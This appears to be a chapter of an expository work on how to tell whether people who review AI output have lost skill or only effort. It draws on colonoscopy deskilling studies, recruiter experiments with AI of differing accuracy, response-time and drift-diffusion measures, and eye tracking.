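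Casner and colleagues concluded that how well pilots retain these mental skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while supervising the automation. If so, lost effort turns into lost skill over time, because a pilot who stops working out where the aircraft is while the autopilot navigates also stops practicing. Two reviewers with the same job, the same AI and the same years of experience could then have kept very different amounts of skill, and a department-wide average would hide the difference.

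Under American federal rules (10 CFR 55.59, as published on FindLaw), licensed nuclear reactor operators must take written requalification exams and an annual operating test, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renews a licence only if the operator has passed them. The commission can accept the plant's certification that an operator passed, or give its own exam. If an operator does not meet these requirements, the commission may require more training, and proof that the operator completed it successfully, before they return to their duties.

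These tests measure ability under scrutiny. Operators know that a test is coming, can study for it and may lose their licence if they fail, so few will hold back effort. A failure is therefore fairly strong evidence of missing skill, though the occasional person fails because they panic. A pass shows that the operator could handle the tested events that day, perhaps after a fortnight of revision, but not how closely they watch the instruments at four in the morning after months of smooth running.

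A tester can compare reviewers' results on the exam with their results on the night shift, as health researchers do when they measure the know-do gap. The comparison works only if the exam covers what reviewers have to notice at work. Revision makes it less informative for reviewers whose everyday skill has faded, because they can relearn enough to pass in the week before the exam and forget it in the months after. An exam at short notice, on cases like those of the previous month, would leave them less time to relearn.

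## Colonoscopy: detection rates after doctors used AI

Researchers have results from doctors doing colonoscopies (examinations of the large bowel) without AI in their ordinary work, both before and after the doctors began using it. They did not get such results from the pilots and reactor operators.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor (an *endoscopist*) pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then draws it slowly back while checking the lining on a screen for growths called polyps. The doctor looks especially for *adenomas*, polyps that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer, but *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 15,000 colonoscopies, repeated straight away, which found that doctors missed 26% of adenomas.

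The AI analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the mark is right and whether to remove the growth. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't help with lining that the doctor has left hidden behind a fold.

The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Across 44 randomised trials, the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Spadaccini and colleagues report that each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate is associated with a 3% lower risk that their patients later develop cancer.

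Unlike a catch rate, the detection rate is calculated over all patients, including those with no adenoma, so it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It also counts only the first adenoma found in each patient, so a doctor who finds one and misses three scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. And it leaves out false alarms, where the doctor removes a harmless growth by mistake. We therefore can't calculate sensitivity or criterion from it.

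### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. Doctors treated patients without AI help on the off days, and the researchers compared those days with the three months before the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

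In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Only four doctors had a higher detection rate afterwards. The rate fell at all four centres, but unevenly, from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall only if the four centres' combined starting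 rate that autumn was high by chance.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy better shows what the doctors may have lost, because it is proportional to the share of adenomas they catch. It fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.071). If the doctors caught 74% of adenomas at first, in line with the 26% miss rate, and patients had equally many adenomas in both periods, the doctors would have caught about 59% afterwards.

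The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). The doctors may have missed only the less dangerous growths, but there were so few advanced adenomas that the confidence interval includes a fall of about half.

### Lost skill or less attention

Budzyń and colleagues describe a detrimental effect on the doctors' capability, and there is a case for that interpretation. The AI was off, so the doctors had no advice to defer to. They were experts, and the AI had been doing part of their searching on other days.

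The main objection is that three months is a short time to lose a skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggested that they may just have changed their habits. The doctors also kept practising without AI. After it arrived, they did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study, or 47%, without it. People who still do nearly half their work unaided shouldn't lose the skill in three months, unless it is far more fragile than the flying skills of the Boeing pilots.

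The researchers' explanation is mostly about effort. They think doctors come to over-rely on the AI and then pay less attention when it is off. They told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on.

A doctor may pay less attention to polyps for reasons other than laziness. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe *skill reallocation*, in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and turn to other parts. An endoscopist with AI might spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining. That is sensible while the AI is on, but when it's off, the scanning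 gets too little attention.

In the months after the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). If the doctors had only become worse at recognising polyps, the AI's marks on the screen should have made up for much of the loss. A drop even with the AI on would suggest a cause the AI can't correct, such as lining that the camera never showed, or patients with fewer adenomas. This argument is fairly weak, because AI often adds little in routine practice. At the Stanford clinic of Margaret Zhou, who reviewed the Polish study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without.

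The 25.3% detection rate with AI is 2.9 points higher than the unassisted rate in the same months, but no higher than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues note that many randomised trials also compare colonoscopies with and without AI over the same period. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, those trials overstate its benefit.

### Different patients, a busier clinic or winter

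The patients seen after the AI's introduction were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients, so a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about two points. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the rate. Adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

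So the recorded differences explain little. But the adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

Commentators also noticed that the number of colonoscopies had risen 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The true rise may have been larger, because the later figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre. Osmani suggested that a heavier workload could have left the doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. If patients with symptoms replaced people who came for screening, the doctors may have been no busier than before. Checking this would require each doctor's total number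 of colonoscopies, including screening, but the study counted only diagnostic ones.

Each of the four centres contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier count, which is surprisingly even for independent clinics over three months. Budzyń and colleagues describe the sample as all diagnostic colonoscopies that met their criteria, so the evenness may be chance. But if the centres supplied a round number of cases, the rise in volume is not evidence about workload.

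The suspension matters even if the doctors were no busier, because it changed which patients came in just as the AI was introduced. The season changed too, since the earlier period ran from September to early December and the later one into March, and both doctors and patients may differ in winter. The study had no centres without AI observed over the same months, which would have shown how much of the drop in detection came from the season and the suspension. In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with careful control conditions. Sánchez likewise concludes that studies like this one don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

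### Withdrawal time

Colonoscopy already has a measure of effort that might have helped, called *withdrawal time*. This is the number of minutes the doctor spends drawing the camera back from the far end of the bowel, which is when most of the inspection happens. The Polish researchers had no data on it. They list this among their limitations, and Zhou considers the gap important.

If doctors who used to take nine minutes had been taking six on days without AI, the study would have had direct evidence of reduced effort. They might also have lost some skill, but lost skill would no longer have been needed to explain the fall in detection rates. An unchanged time would have been less informative, because a doctor can spend nine minutes watching the screen without really searching it, or search as hard as ever and no longer notice a flat, pale growth.

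The measure has some practical problems:

- Removing a polyp takes time, so doctors who find more polyps have longer withdrawals. Researchers therefore usually compare only patients from whom the doctor removed nothing.
- The AI itself changes the time. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, it adds about 0.15 to 0.57 minutes on average. Some of that probably goes on checking false marks, which is work but isn't searching.
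- The change may be too small to see. In a randomised trial of 1,373 people, which appears among the abstracts in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the median was nine minutes both with and without AI.

Comparing withdrawal times in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after AI was introduced, avoids the second problem. The times need to be recorded in seconds, because rounding to the minute would hide a half-minute change in many individual examinations.

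### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

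The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate while it was on (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84). Neither group's rate differed significantly between the two phases without AI.

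Most of the gain that the inexperienced doctors seem to keep in the table comes from a change in who did the work. Three of the seven had low detection rates from the start and did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four went from a detection rate of 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it. The statistical model, which compares each doctor with themselves, gives an odds ratio of 1.03.

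It's also hard to say how well these doctors would have done without the AI. On average, the last phase came about 17 months after the first, and people who are still learning should improve in that time. Ordinary progress could therefore have offset a loss caused by the AI. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though time since a doctor's first colonoscopy had no significant effect in their data.

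For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Their detection rate before AI was 28.3%, which is odds of 0.283 / 0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying those odds by the lower limit of 0.76 gives 0.30, a rate of about 23%. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, and also with a rise to about 31%.

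Three of the six experienced doctors did worse in the last phase and three did better. Their detection rates before AI ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, a spread much larger than any average change. With so few doctors, one or two who reacted strongly to the AI could shift the result in either direction.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A rough comparison of their odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

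### Why the two studies might really differ

Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. The Polish rate includes laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. The Norwegian rate leaves out everything under 5 mm, and most of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny. If doctors who get used to AI mainly stop noticing tiny growths, the loss would lower the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one. The Norwegian doctors also judged size themselves, by comparing the polyp with an instrument in the picture, so a 4 mm polyp that a doctor rounds up to 5 mm counts toward the rate.

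Pedersen and colleagues stress timing as an explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI.

This would fit lost effort well, but it also fits a skill that comes back with practice. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which gave them plenty of chances to relearn. An average detection rate over the whole phase would hide a poor first month. Comparing each doctor's first 30 colonoscopies after using the AI with their last 30 would show whether they started poorly. The registry should already hold the data.

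The Norwegian doctors also knew that researchers were studying them. They had agreed to the use of their results and had taken a course on the study's procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, an editorial about another trial, Puig and Pellisé (2026) suggest that taking part in a study can make endoscopists more alert and improve their results. This mild accountability could keep effort up in all three phases, so that the figures would reflect only lost skill. The Polish researchers collected their data afterwards from existing records. Their doctors worked at centres in an AI trial, so they were also under some observation, but they had less reason to think that anyone would compare their unaided work before and after they began using AI.

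That is one of several differences between the studies. If it were the only one, a fall in Poland and none in Norway would point to lost effort. But the two studies also used different AI systems, and the experienced Norwegians may not have relied on theirs enough to become dependent on it. The system didn't improve their results, and some of the study's doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

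Longer exposure to AI doesn't seem to produce a steady decline, at least in Japan. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a study that followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study kept improving in colonoscopies done without AI, while the others stayed about the same. This is some evidence against lasting skill loss. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill, as with the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study. The Japanese study also had no group that never used AI.

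A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the colonoscopies without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The study didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' matching missed. But if the AI does distract doctors, their detection rate can hold steady or rise while their search for dangerous growths gets worse, and researchers should report large and small adenomas separately.

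### What one more arm would have settled

The Polish researchers could have added an incentive. On the mornings of a random half of the days without AI, the centres could have told doctors that a senior colleague would go through that day's recordings with them. Randomising would have made the patients similar on both sets of days. If detection had returned to 28% on the days with the announcement and stayed at 22% on the others, that would have shown that the patients had the adenomas and the doctors could still find them. Most of the fall would then have been due to lost effort, provided that the same announcement didn't raise the detection rate of doctors who had never used AI by as much.

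If detection had not recovered, the result would have been much harder to interpret, since it could mean lost skill, patients with fewer adenomas or a weak incentive. The arm would also have required a larger study. Detecting a rise from 22.4% to 28.4% with 80% power takes about 820 colonoscopies in each half, and the study had only 648 done without AI after AI was introduced.

The researchers could have tested the doctors on video without needing extra patients. The test could have used recorded withdrawals with polyps at known moments, along with stretches of clean bowel whose folds and bubbles might be mistaken for polyps. Each doctor could have taken it once before the AI arrived and again three months later. Every doctor would have seen the same bowels, so neither the season nor the suspended screening programme could have affected the result. The doctors could have taken the test on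 a quiet afternoon, with a bonus for accuracy.

If the whole fall had come from a lost ability to recognise polyps, the catch rate on video should have dropped about as much as in the clinic, from 74% to 59% on the earlier assumptions. With 50 polyps in each test, the 19 doctors would have made 950 judgements before and 950 after. That is enough to measure the change to within roughly four points, or somewhat more allowing for differences between doctors, so a 15-point drop would have been clear. A catch rate that stayed near 74%, with no more false alarms, would have shown that the doctors could still recognise polyps when they tried.

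A video test can't show whether a doctor has become worse at flattening folds and looking behind them, because whoever made the recording has already steered the camera. To test that, the doctor would have to handle the colonoscope, perhaps in a model bowel with artificial polyps hidden where only a careful withdrawal would reveal them.

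## Response times as evidence of effort

Clinics have to time withdrawals deliberately, but most reviewers of AI output work at a screen, where software can log how long each item was open before they approved it. In such a log, the easiest sign of lost effort to spot is an approval made faster than anyone could read the item. Someone who approves a 200-word letter after three seconds hasn't checked it, however skilled they are.

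Educational testers have long dealt with the same problem, because pupils who don't care about a test click through it. In 2005 Wise and Kong proposed a measure called *response-time effort*. Each item gets a *threshold*, the shortest time in which someone could plausibly have made a real attempt at it. Then

response-time effort = items that took at least their threshold time / all items

Answers below the threshold tend to be right about as often as random guesses, which is good evidence that most of them are guesses.

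In this invented example, a reviewer approves ten AI-drafted letters. The tester allows one second for every ten words, a pace more than twice as fast as most adults read.

| Length of draft | Threshold | Seconds spent on each draft | Drafts at or above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 6 s | 9, 4, 14, 7, 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 200 words | 20 s | 31, 12, 45, 9, 26 | 3 of 5 |

The reviewer's response-time effort is 6/10, or 60%. A six-second threshold for every draft would have given 80%, because it would have counted nine seconds as enough time to review a long letter, when that is enough only for a short one.

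A tester can base the time threshold on an item's length, or plot all the times for the item. If some people click straight through and others read, the plot has a narrow hump near zero and a wide one at longer times, and the threshold belongs in the dip between them. A third method uses accuracy. Reviewers who haven't read an item flag errors no more often than correct work, so the threshold is the shortest time at which reviewers flag planted errors more often than clean items. This method needs many planted errors. With any method, it's wise to set the threshold low, so that items reviewed faster than that are almost certainly unread, even though some slower ones will be unread too.

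Response-time effort is therefore an upper bound on the share of items inspected (e), which can sometimes show whether a catch rate fell because of lost effort or lost skill. The hypothetical reviewer whose catch rate fell from 80% to 50% had either stopped inspecting 37.5% of items or kept inspecting everything with less skill. If the log shows that 37.5% of items were approved impossibly fast, the reviewer inspected at most 62.5% of items and caught at least 80% of the errors among them, so skill has not fallen. If the log shows no impossibly fast approvals, the upper bound is 100% and both explanations remain possible.

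*An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduced a statistical model that makes a similar correction to test scores by including response time in the estimate of each person's proficiency. Any such correction is weaker when people choose which items to rush. If reviewers rush the drafts that look fine at a glance, the errors in the remaining drafts are the more obvious ones, so the catch rate on those drafts overstates the reviewers' skill.

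Wise and Gao (2017) also note, in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, that response-time effort is meant for multiple-choice questions that people must answer before moving on. Reviewers often move around more freely. A programmer may read a change carefully in their own editor and open the review page only to click the button, so the log will show a four-second approval.

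### Evidence and caution in quick decisions

Thresholds detect only the most obvious lack of effort. For quick decisions between two answers, psychologists have the *drift-diffusion model*, which uses response times and accuracy together. In this model, a person deciding whether a small patch of a scan is suspicious takes in evidence gradually, and some of it is misleading. The evidence moves a running total up towards "suspicious" or down towards "normal", and the person answers when the total reaches the upper or lower limit.

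The *drift rate* (v) is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. It is higher when the person sees more in the image, because they are skilled or attentive or the image is easy. The *boundary separation* (a) is the distance between the two limits. A cautious person sets the limits far apart, takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. Boundary separation differs from the criterion (c), which describes how far someone leans towards one of the two answers. The *nondecision time* (Ter) is the time taken to see the image and press the key.

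Experiments reviewed by Ratcliff and McKoon support these labels. Harder images lowered the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence people wanted before answering.

Fitting the full model takes a lot of data and specialist software. *The EZ-Diffusion Model* (Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman, 2007) is a simpler version that needs only the proportion of correct answers (P), and the mean (MRT) and variance (VRT) of the times for correct answers, in seconds. With L = ln[P / (1 − P)], and the random noise in the evidence set to 1 as the unit of measurement,

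v = { L × [P − ½ − P(1 − P)L] / VRT }^¼

a = L / v

Ter = MRT − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

Many published values of v and a are ten times smaller because they were calculated with the noise set to 0.1 instead of 1. The formula for v holds when P is above one half.

Suppose a reviewer judges patches of scans before an AI arrives and again a year later. The table gives the first result and two hypothetical later ones:

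| | Correct (P) | Mean time | Variance | Drift rate (v) | Boundary separation (a) | Nondecision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 95.3% | 1.00 s | 0.188 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 s |
| Later, less cautious | 81.8% | 0.61 s | 0.0278 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 s |
| Later, weaker evidence | 81.8% | 1.25 s | 0.445 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.40 s |

In the first row, L is ln(0.953 / 0.047), or about 3.01. The quantity in curly brackets is about 5.1, and its fourth root is 1.50. Dividing 3.01 by 1.50 gives a boundary separation of 2.00.

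Accuracy falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, so you couldn't tell them apart by accuracy alone. In the second row, the reviewer takes in evidence as fast as before but settles for half as much. In the third, the reviewer wants as much evidence as before but takes it in half as fast.

If the boundary falls but the drift rate stays the same, the reviewer very probably still has the skill for this kind of judgement. A lower drift rate is harder to interpret, because evidence also comes in slowly when someone is not paying full attention. The tester would have to repeat the test with a bonus to see whether the drift rate recovers. A fall in both is also ambiguous, because lost skill can make someone less cautious. When the evidence is so weak that waiting barely improves the odds, it is sensible to guess early.

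The estimates are also fragile. If the phone rings during one of the 250 decisions in the first row and that decision takes 60 seconds, the variance rises from 0.188 to about 14, and the formulas give a drift rate of 0.51 and a boundary separation of 5.9. A competent reviewer then appears to have lost two thirds of their drift rate and become extremely cautious. The tester has to remove such outliers by a rule chosen before seeing the results. A mistake in converting units can distort the estimates in a similar way, since a variance calculated in milliseconds has to be divided by a million, not a thousand, to convert it to seconds. Even without mistakes, 50 decisions per person give very scattered estimates.

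The simple formulas also assume that the reviewer starts with no lean toward approving or flagging. Reviewers of an accurate AI expect most items to be correct, so they start closer to "approve". This lean shows in their response times, because they approve clean items faster than they wrongly flag them and miss errors faster than they catch them. A test in which half the items contain errors reduces the lean, though reviewers may bring the habit from work. If the lean remains, the tester needs the full model, which can include it.

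None of this applies to an hour of code review. The model describes a single decision, usually made within a second or two, from evidence that accumulates at a steady rate. A programmer reviewing a large change reads some files, runs a test, returns to the first file with a new suspicion, answers a message and perhaps asks what the change is for. The total time includes waiting as well as reading, and the outcome may be a list of comments instead of a yes or no. Even if the model did fit, few people do the hundreds of comparable hour-long reviews it would need. The tester could at most apply it to a narrow exercise, such as deciding whether a single line of code contains a fault, and the result would describe only that skill.

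### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI that recruiters used and measured how long they spent on each job application. He paid 181 recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus up to $20 for accuracy, to judge 44 applications each and pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a set level. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

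Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without it. His analysis uses those 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | Time per application | Correct decisions |
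|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 s | 72.3% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 18.8 s | 74.4% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 30.2 s | 75.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI took about ten seconds longer than the others. Random assignment and a session of about an hour rule out lost skill, so this is good evidence that people put in less time when they expect the AI to be right. But recruiters with the better AI were not reliably faster than those with no AI (a difference of 1.4 seconds, standard error 1.7), so it is clearer that the weaker AI slowed people down than that the better one reduced their effort.

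Recruiters with the weaker AI took longer, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of recruiters with the better AI (p = 0.52). The claim that recruiters did worse with the better AI rests on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were in each decision, and the difference on that measure was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). All groups clicked about eight or nine times per application to open sections of it, and recruiters with the weaker AI did not look at significantly more information. They presumably spent the extra seconds thinking about the same material, or hesitating between their own view and the AI's.

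Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its recommendations. They were right 74% of the time because they overruled it too often. Dell'Acqua reports that they followed it about 74% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and about a fifth of its right ones. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. The 95% is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, though the weaker AI may have made more obvious mistakes. So we can't say how much of the difference came from the extra ten seconds.

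Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had been performing "well" and had made "some". He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. That seems right, because the difference in time is several times its standard error. The study is well known, and Harvard's HBS AI Institute counts it among its foundational research, but people often cite it for the accuracy result, which is weaker than the time result.

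Dell'Acqua's data also suggest that people can work faster without taking less care. Recruiters with the weaker AI took about 12 seconds longer than the control group in the first 16 of the 32 applications, but only about eight seconds longer in the last 16. Their accuracy stayed about three points above the control group's, so they had probably become more efficient. A manager who saw only the times would have thought they were making less effort.

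### Working alone before asking for help

Total time doesn't show how much of the work the person did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) recorded how long people worked on a problem before they asked an AI for help. The study follows up on the earlier puzzle experiment, in which people who often used the AI ended up slower and less accurate than people who never did.

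The 124 participants solved the same kind of puzzle throughout, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again. They earned one point for each solved puzzle, and money for their points. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

In the last phase, accuracy was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.91), but the group that had easy access to AI help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI. As in the earlier study, this looks more like weaker learning, made up for with extra time, than lost effort.

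The researchers then calculated each person's *solo share*, the fraction of their time on a puzzle that came before the first request for help, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase. Someone who never asked for help has a solo share of 100%. People with a higher solo share improved more between the first and last phases. The number of requests was not associated with improvement after the researchers accounted for initial ability. In their model, each additional minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times afterwards.

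This evidence is suggestive at best. The 95% interval for the association runs from 0.002 to 0.246, so it only just excludes zero. Only 49 of the 124 participants ever asked for help, so the differences in solo share among people who asked come from a small group. People also chose when to ask, and those who enjoy puzzles may both work longer before asking and learn faster. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result an association. Their estimate of ability also rises with faster answers, so someone who became more careful, and so slower, during the experiment would look less able.

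Solo share is still a promising measure for reviewers, because it separates their own work from the AI's. A radiology department could log how long each doctor studies a scan before switching on the AI's marks. If that time shrinks from 40 seconds to five over a year, the doctors are relying more on the AI, even if the total time per scan hasn't changed. If skill depends on practice, the drop would also be an early warning of skill loss, while the department can still act. The measure doesn't work when the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start, as when someone edits an AI's draft.

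### Fast experts and slow idlers

Reviewers may respond quickly for reasons other than low effort. An experienced reviewer may recognise a fault at a glance that a beginner needs minutes to find. Organisations usually buy the AI to save time, and it can do so without any loss of care. If it highlights the one paragraph that differs from a standard contract, reading only that paragraph may be enough, and a time threshold based on the length of the whole contract would be too high.

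Experts aren't always fast, however. Among the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who worked without AI, those who reported considerable experience took slightly longer per application than the others (20.9 seconds against 18.3) and were slightly more accurate. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that expertise explains a senior reviewer's four-second approvals. They can check whether that reviewer catches planted errors at that speed.

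Long response times don't prove effort either. A draft can stay open while the reviewer is on the phone, and a reviewer who knows the software is timing them can wait before clicking. Even real effort may not improve accuracy. Johnson's high-stakes participants took longer over each decision but were no more accurate.

A reviewer who has lost skill may also be quick. Someone who can no longer follow the code has little to gain from reading it for longer, and may give up and approve it early. In the log, this looks the same as an expert who didn't try. A bonus can help to tell the two apart, as it did with the American pupils who gave up on an unpaid mathematics test.

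### Comparing accuracy at the same speed

The tester can learn more by comparing how many errors exposed and comparison reviewers catch when they spend the same time on an item. In this invented example, both exposed reviewers have an overall catch rate of 41%, against 73% for the comparison reviewers:

| Time on item | Comparison reviewers: share of errors, catch rate | Hurried reviewer: share of errors, catch rate | Less skilled reviewer: share of errors, catch rate |
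|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 s | 10%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 10%, 8% |
| 10 to 30 s | 30%, 60% | 30%, 60% | 30%, 34% |
| Over 30 s | 60%, 90% | 20%, 90% | 60%, 50% |
| All items | 73% | 41% | 41% |

Hurried reviewers seldom take their time, but when they do, they review as well as anyone. Less skilled reviewers take as long as the comparison reviewers but catch far fewer errors at every response time above ten seconds. The tester should also compare false alarms at each response time, in case one group is just flagging more readily.

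The comparison is fair only if the items in each row are equally hard, and they may not be when reviewers choose their own pace. Reviewers spend longer on items that look odd, so one who spends longer on only 20% of the errors may have picked the easiest ones to recognise. The tester can prevent this by showing each item for 5, 15 or 45 seconds, chosen at random, then removing it and requiring a decision. A gap in sensitivity (d') that remains at 45 seconds can't come from hurrying. It can still come from looking without concentrating, so the test also needs a bonus for accuracy. Fixed times suit short drafts and images better than long documents.

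Comparing response times on items with and without errors can help show whether reviewers noticed errors in the items they approved. Suppose reviewers normally approve a clean letter after 20 seconds and spend 45 seconds on a letter in which they catch an error. If they also spend about 20 seconds on letters whose errors they miss, nothing in those letters slowed them down. They either weren't reading or couldn't see the problem. If they instead spend 32 seconds on those letters, they probably noticed something and let it go. That suggests deference to the AI or a strict criterion for flagging errors, and neither more effort nor retraining in how to spot errors would be the obvious remedy.

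In this test, the clean and faulty letters have to be as alike as possible, because an error can change how long a text takes to read. The tester can prepare two versions of each letter, one with the error and one without, and give each version to half the reviewers. A difference of a few seconds is small compared with the variation between people and between letters, so the test needs far more than ten letters per reviewer and works better for a department than for one person.

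Neither comparison detects a reviewer who keeps a letter open for 20 seconds while thinking about something else. Logs of clicks and scrolling help a little, but a short letter fits on one screen, so a reviewer can read it without clicking or scrolling. The tester would have to record where on the page the reviewer was looking.

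## Eye movements and records of what was inspected

An eye tracker can record where a reviewer looks. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes one that sits in front of the screen and shines two infrared lights at the person's eyes. A camera picks up the reflections, and software works out where on the screen the person is looking.

When people look at a still image, their eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is a *fixation*, and the total time the eyes spend on a spot is its *dwell time*. People see fine detail only near the point of fixation, so researchers usually count everything within two or three degrees of it as looked at. On a screen 60 cm away, 2.5 degrees is about 2.6 cm.

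Kundel and Nodine used such recordings to study why radiologists miss lung nodules, small spots on a chest X-ray that may be cancer. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they sorted the misses by how long the radiologist's eyes had stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule:

| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
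| Search error | Never came near the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition error | Stayed near it for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed near it for longer, but the radiologist did not report it | about 45% |

For a reviewer of AI output, a search error suggests lost effort, because the reviewer never looked at the problem and so couldn't judge it. A decision error suggests missing skill, because the reviewer had time to see the problem and still passed it. It could also come from deference, if the reviewer noticed something odd but trusted the AI. A recognition error could come from a hurried glance or from a lost ability to spot the abnormality.

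Take the reviewer from the earlier example, whose catch rate fell from 80% to 50%. Suppose an eye tracker had been running both times, with 100 planted errors in each test:

| | Caught | Missed, never looked at | Missed, brief look | Missed, long look | Catch rate on errors looked at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 80 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 85% |
| Later, looking less | 50 | 41 | 3 | 6 | 85% |
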